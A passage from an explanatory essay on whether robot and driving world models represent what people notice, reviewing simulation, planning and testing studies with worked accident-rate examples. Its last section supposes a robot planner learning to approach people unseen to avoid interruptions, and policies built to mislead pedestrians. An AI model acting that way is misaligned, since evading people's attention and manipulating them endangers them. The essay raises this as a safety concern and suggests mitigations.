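where p₊ and p₋ are the proportions who go left after the researcher adds or subtracts v. If these were 70% and 30% for people who want the pan, and 35% and 65% for people with plates, I would be 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. A vector that simply pushed everyone to the left would give zero.

Random vectors of the same length should have little effect on I. The pan should also stay where it is, so a person who now goes to the wrong cupboard should find it empty. If a second person in the kitchen watched the move, the change should not affect where they go.

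Several results would count against representation. The clearest would be a belief probe that did no better than its controls at any layer, even though other probes could read from the same activations the pan's position and whether the person had been watching. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they used the wrong labels, so the researcher would first have to try other labels and nonlinear probes. If the probe succeeded but I was no larger at any layer than with random vectors, the belief would be readable but there would be no evidence that the model uses it. If the probe worked only when people turned their backs, the model would have learned a rule about turned backs that didn't cover a person standing behind a fridge door.

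## What this means for the safety of robots and vehicles

Engineers use world models with robots and vehicles in three ways. A robot can plan by simulating candidate actions in the model before it moves. Developers can train a robot's policy in environments the model generates, and they can test a finished policy there before releasing it.

The harm from a world model that omits what people notice depends on how the model is used. A robot that plans with it can make a bad choice, though it may still have time to correct it. Training a robot with the model can cause it to make that choice repeatedly. If the same model is used for testing, the people who decide whether to release the robot may not discover the problem.

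### An accident rate 21 times too low

Suppose the kitchen robot often carries hot pans behind people. In 20% of these encounters the person hasn't noticed the robot, and in 10% of those cases they step back into the pan. When the person has noticed, contact follows only 0.1% of the time. (All of these figures are illustrative.) The true rate of contact is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%.

If developers test the robot in a simulator where everyone notices it, the simulated contact rate is 0.1%, about 21 times too low. A video model with Omniscient Bias, whose generated people act on the facts instead of their beliefs, could produce this kind of error. The simulator would model four in five encounters correctly, but about 96% of contacts happen in the other fifth.

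More simulation wouldn't help, because a million simulated encounters would only give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. Staging 150 real encounters with a cold, padded pan would be more useful. The chance of at least one contact would be about 96% at the true rate but only 14% at the simulator's rate, assuming people behave as they would at home.

The simulator can also overestimate the collision rate. If nobody in the simulator ever noticed the robot, the rate would be 10%, nearly five times too high. Developers might then make the robot too cautious to be useful, or get used to dismissing simulated collisions as flaws in the simulator.

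### Planning by rollout

Suppose the robot can sound a chime before it passes someone. The chime costs a second and reduces the share of people who haven't noticed from 20% to 5%. The true rate of contact falls to

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

In a world model where everyone has already noticed, the chime doesn't change the prediction, so a planner designed to save time would never use it.

However, the robot gets a new camera image after each step and plans again. If the model wrongly predicted that the person would step aside, the next image will show them still there, and the robot can stop if it still has enough distance. The prediction matters most when the person could move into the robot's path faster than the robot can stop.

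*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models help agents that plan in this way. The world model generates a video of each candidate plan, and a second module scores the videos and chooses a plan. The four tasks were identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

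On the object task, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a general video model. That rose to 62.6% after Wan2.1 was trained further on videos paired with actions. Across models, success depended more on how closely the predicted views matched the real results of the agent's actions than on how good the images looked. Success also rose with the number of simulations per episode, from 53.4% with about three to 61.0% with about eleven for one model.

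The gains were smaller for the robot arm. The best world model raised the success rate of an agent based on a vision-language model from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes. A weaker starting policy improved much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view.

None of the four tasks involves another person, so these results don't show whether the models predict people well enough for planning. One of the scoring methods would also be unsafe around people. In the photograph task, agents did better when the planner chose the video that came closest to the goal photograph than when a vision-language model judged the videos (48.6% against 45.1% with Wan2.1). This method works in an empty building, but like RoboJEPA's score, it doesn't penalize collisions that don't show in the final image.

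Even perfect forecasts don't help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. In four interactive tasks, including navigation and moving objects, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. Access to it still lowered the average success rate of six models, left one model's rate unchanged, and raised the rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini by one or two points. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator in nearly every episode, had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. When the researchers forced the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

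Qian and colleagues found that some agents kept simulating without making progress, while others used the simulator to confirm their first guess instead of comparing alternatives. The agents also misread forecasts. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A planner like RoboJEPA's avoids some of these problems because its search always compares many candidate plans. But if a language model decides when a kitchen robot should consult its world model, an accurate prediction that someone will step backwards protects that person only if the language model requests the prediction and acts on it.

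### Whether other road users react

A lane change can be safe if the driver behind slows down and dangerous if they don't, so driving simulators need other vehicles that react. The simplest simulators replay a recording, so their vehicles can't react. If the tested car brakes where the recorded car kept going, the car behind drives into it. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) describes some alternatives. DriveArena moves the other vehicles with a separate traffic model and draws the result with a video model. GAIA-4 keeps most of the recorded scene but can add vehicles that respond to the tested car. Other models predict the whole video from the car's planned movements.

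In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured reactions directly in models that predict vehicles' trajectories without generating video. They changed the tested car's path in 2,636 recorded scenes, for example by having it change lanes or slow down. They chose paths that would cause conflicts other drivers could reasonably avoid. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the tested car in 83% of the scenes.

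The table compares six models' results on this test with their results on an older kind of test, in which the model also controls the tested car. Collisions are the average number of surrounding vehicles per scene that hit the tested car and were at fault. This number was 0.98 for replayed recordings.

| Model | Average distance from recorded paths (metres) | Collisions when the model also controls the car | Collisions when the car is independent |
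|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.141 |

SMART had 11 times as many collisions when the tested car was controlled independently as when SMART controlled every vehicle. A model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them, so the car always does what the model predicted when it moved the others. But coordination explains only part of the difference, because the independent car also followed paths chosen to cause trouble. The comparison with replayed recordings is fairer, and there SMART avoided about 86% of the collisions. So these models do react to the tested car, but they still fail to avoid many conflicts that a reasonable driver could.

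The table also shows that how closely a model matches recorded paths is a poor guide to how well it predicts reactions. MTR's predictions were the furthest from the recorded paths, yet it had less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG when the car was independent.

Models trained on recordings may also treat associations as the effects of actions, as with people stepping aside for the kitchen robot. Human drivers tend to change lanes when the car behind has already left room, so a model could wrongly predict that the car behind will also make room for a reckless lane change. *CounterScene* (2026) makes the related criticism that most driving models that work from overhead layouts treat interactions as correlations.

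Researchers have begun to build reactions into video models. Seo and colleagues argue that traffic is hard to learn from ordinary video because vehicles hide one another and the same movement in pixels can correspond to different speeds at different distances. Their baseline sometimes made vehicles disappear at busy junctions. BirdDreams therefore generates a simple overhead map as a second video, and the networks that generate the two videos exchange information throughout. Human evaluators judged its vehicles' behavior more realistic than that of vehicles in a model that generated only the view from the car.

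*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Part of the model predicts the positions and velocities of the surrounding road users from the recent video and the car's planned path, and a video generator uses these predictions. In the researchers' own study, people compared ReactDrive's videos with those of five other models and preferred its road users' reactions in 96.0% of 623 comparisons. They also preferred its picture quality 91.8% of the time, which may have influenced their judgment of the reactions.

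When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their model that predicts other road users, the FID image score improved slightly, from 23.64 to 23.47 (lower is better). But the share of frames with a possible collision rose from 0.26% to 0.45%, and from 0.48% to 0.90% for lane changes. Choosing between the two versions by FID would therefore favor the one with more possible collisions.

Fewer collisions don't necessarily make a simulator more accurate, though. Nobody knows how many collisions these maneuvers would have caused on a real road, and a model in which everyone always made way would get a perfect score of zero collisions. ReactDrive's design could add to this problem because it makes a single prediction of everyone's movements for each planned path, and only the video generation is random. If a driver has an 80% chance of noticing the car, the model has no direct way to represent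 both possibilities. Its overhead positions and velocities also don't include where a driver or pedestrian is looking, so the model would have to get that from the video.

### Training in generated environments

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for training agents in world models when real actions are expensive, as they are for robots. Training with real people would also endanger them. But a policy trained in a world model adapts to whatever behavior the model generates, including its mistakes.

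Suppose that during training the robot loses 1 point for waiting for someone to move and 100 points for contact. In the simulator where everyone notices the robot, it loses an average of 0.1 points by passing behind a person, so the policy learns to pass. At the true rate of contact, it would lose an average of 2.08 points, and the policy should have learned to wait. In a real kitchen, the robot will still pass behind people. It has no rollout to compare with what happens there, so it will continue to do this unless developers collect new data and retrain it.

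A policy trained with vehicles that never react to it may also become too cautious. It may learn that it can't merge into busy traffic, and then wait indefinitely for a gap.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that better reactions in generated video can improve a policy. They trained the same driving planner on real data alone, on real data plus videos from Cosmos 3, and on real data plus videos from ReactDrive. The first two versions each scored 83.8 on a combined measure of safety and progress, and the ReactDrive version scored 85.1. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.8% to 98.4%. The ReactDrive videos differed in other ways too, so better reactions may not account for the whole gain. The benchmark, NAVSIM, also uses traffic that doesn't react to the tested car, so these results don't show how the planner would perform among drivers who respond to it.

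Generated environments for robots often leave people out. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation and then varies the scene's appearance, the arrangement of objects, the clutter, the physics, the robot's state and the camera position. The company says policies can learn complex tasks this way without real training data. But the list of variations doesn't include people entering the workspace, and training without people doesn't teach a policy to watch for them.

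Developers can add rare events on purpose. In *RISE* (2026), a video model generates a 10-second clip of an incident from a frame of a real drive and a written description. The same method could produce clips of kitchens in which 20% of people haven't noticed the robot. Developers would have to choose that percentage, ideally from observations of real people, because the video model wouldn't supply it. The model would also have to show those people behaving as if they hadn't noticed the robot, and on MindWorldBench the best model turned a stated mental state into the right action only about 60% of the time.

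### Testing before release

Errors about people are easiest to miss in testing. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested robot policies in generated video. The researchers adapted the Veo 2 video model to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record as it moved. They ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator and on real robots, with 80 combinations of scenes and instructions, and people judged whether each 8-second attempt succeeded. The study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots, counting those with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

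The simulator ranked the policies accurately. It also predicted which changes to a scene would cause the most trouble for the strongest policy, with a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real success rates. But the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, and in some videos an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

A ranking can be enough to choose between two policies for packing a lunch bag. Deciding whether to release a robot also requires knowing how often it will hurt someone, which a ranking doesn't show. The ranking can also be wrong if the simulator models people incorrectly. Suppose a cautious version of the kitchen robot slows down near everyone and touches people in 0.2% of encounters, whether or not they have noticed it. In the simulator where everyone notices, the original robot touches people in 0.1% of encounters, so it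 looks twice as safe. With real people, its rate is 2.08%, about ten times the cautious robot's.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for dangerous behavior. An image editor added hazards to pictures of the robot's workspace, and Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenes in which the safe action depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one, someone told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper moved towards the block and touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without removing the scissors. The researchers set up both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behavior.

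This is a good use of a simulator because it revealed a real problem without putting anyone's hand at risk. But the model only had to represent a hand, not a person who might notice the gripper and pull the hand away. The real-world test presumably used an artificial hand, which couldn't react either. Such a test can expose a policy that ignores people, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would touch people who move.

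Using the same world model for planning and testing makes these errors harder to detect. DreamDojo can serve both purposes, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. It learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video, with latent actions in place of motor commands. If a model like this simulated everyone as noticing the robot, the planner would choose routes that depend on people moving, and the test would miss the error because the simulated people would move. Developers should test with a different simulator, or at least first check how the simulated people behave, for instance with the blocked-view test.

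Investigators may also want to use a world model after an incident, to ask what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show why the usual method fails. Suppose a recording shows a car coming out of a side street, and an investigator asks what would have happened if the recorded vehicle had sped up. The usual method gives the world model the video from before the decision and the new action, so it has no information about the car that appeared later. The two predictions are

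p(Y | H, a′)

and

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺),

where H is the earlier video, a′ is the alternative action, Y is what follows, and F⁺ is the rest of the recording. The investigator needs the second prediction, but the usual method provides the first. In matched simulations where the researchers could replay the same scene with a different action, the usual method failed to reproduce the correct outcome with either of the two world models they tested.

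Their experiments assume that other road users don't react, which is reasonable for about a second after the change. In the kitchen, the rest of the recording is also evidence about what the person had noticed. Suppose the robot stopped in time, and an investigator wants to know how likely contact would have been if it had kept going. After the robot stopped, the person didn't look round. If 90% of people who haven't noticed the robot fail to look round, and 10% of those who have, the probability that this person hadn't noticed rises from 20% to

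(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The chance of contact would then have been about 7%, over three times the average of 2.08%. A model that doesn't represent what people notice can't make this correction.

### From a poor model to a real accident

These studies document separate steps between poor representation and injury. Simulated vehicles sometimes fail to react to a car that departs from the recording. A policy that touched a hand in a generated video did the same in a staged test. Agents can also misuse accurate forecasts. None of these studies traces a real accident to a world model that misrepresented people, so the full sequence is an inference.

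In March 2018, an Uber test car running an older kind of software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. But it classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

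The software was a conventional tracking and prediction system, so the crash isn't evidence about learned world models. But it does show that failing to represent a person can contribute to a death even when the sensors have detected them. The software didn't keep track of one person moving steadily across a road, which is among the easier things to represent about an agent and doesn't involve the agent's beliefs.

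### Protection without a model of minds

People who work next to industrial robots already rely on protections that involve no prediction of what they know or want. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025 to include guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One method is to keep a minimum distance between the robot and the person. In simplified form, the distance is

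S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the robot needs to react, T_s is the time it then needs to stop, B is its braking distance, and C is a margin for reach and sensor errors. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, directly towards the robot. For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops over the next 0.4 seconds, with a margin of 20 centimetres, the distance is

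1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

The distance is the same whether the person has noticed the robot, forgotten about it or mistaken it for something else, because the calculation already assumes that they walk straight into its path.

Other methods stop the robot when someone enters its area, or limit the force and pressure of any contact, with different limits for different parts of the body. An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot directly. These protections would also make errors in a world model less serious. Suppose an independent safety system reduced contact with people who haven't noticed the robot from 10% to 0.5%. The overall rate would fall to

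0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.18%,

and the simulator where everyone notices would be off by a factor of less than two, instead of 21. This works only if the safety system uses its own sensors. If it relied on the world model's predictions, the two could fail together.

For a robot arm in a factory, measures like these can be enough, because there is room to keep people away and stopping for a few seconds causes little disruption. A home kitchen is harder to make safe, and the industrial standard does not cover it. If the robot had to stay at least 1.3 metres from people, it would spend much of its time waiting for them to leave. Force limits would let it work closer, but they address pressure and impact, and a hot pan can burn someone who barely touches it. Putting a lid on the pan or waiting for it to cool might protect people better than any prediction of what they will do.

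A robot also can't protect people by keeping its distance when its task is to hand them something. To pass someone a cup of tea, it has to bring its gripper close to their fingers and let go at the right moment. A force sensor can detect that the person is pulling on the cup, which solves part of the problem without a model of their mind. But they might touch the cup only to turn its handle round, or look away just as the robot lets go. Predicting whether they are ready to take the weight would help in these cases.

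In traffic, a separation rule based on the worst case would make normal driving impossible. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and strong braking of 7 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop. People on the pavement are often much closer than that to its path. The car would have to slow to about 20 kilometres per hour to be able to stop within 5 metres. Lower speed limits protect pedestrians whether or not they have noticed the car, but on most streets drivers also depend on predicting that a pedestrian who has seen them will wait. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a collision from behind.

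### When a robot benefits from not being noticed

A robot that can predict what people notice can also use that prediction to avoid being noticed. Suppose the kitchen robot loses points whenever someone interrupts it. With a good model of people's attention, its planner could learn to carry the pan past when they are facing the other way, because being noticed leads to interruptions. This could happen even if nobody programmed the robot to hide. This is an inference from how such planners work, not an experimental result.

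People could also build such systems deliberately. A security robot could follow someone while staying out of their view. A delivery robot could turn its head towards a pedestrian to suggest it will give way, then keep going once they hesitate. A driving policy might learn that pedestrians who have seen the car usually stop, and edge forwards at crossings to make them wait. Edging forwards could improve the policy's safety and progress scores in a simulator, because nobody gets hit and the car arrives sooner.

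As a precaution, developers could restrict how the robot uses its estimate of people's attention. The robot could use the estimate to slow down, stop or sound a chime, but its route planner would not receive it. This would make the robot somewhat less efficient, since it couldn't plan around a person who has clearly seen it and stepped aside. Developers could also penalize the robot for approaching people from where they can't see it, and count how often it passes behind them when a route in front is just as short. The planner might still learn to use other cues to avoid people's attention, such as which way their heads are turned, so developers would need to check its behavior even if they withheld the estimate.
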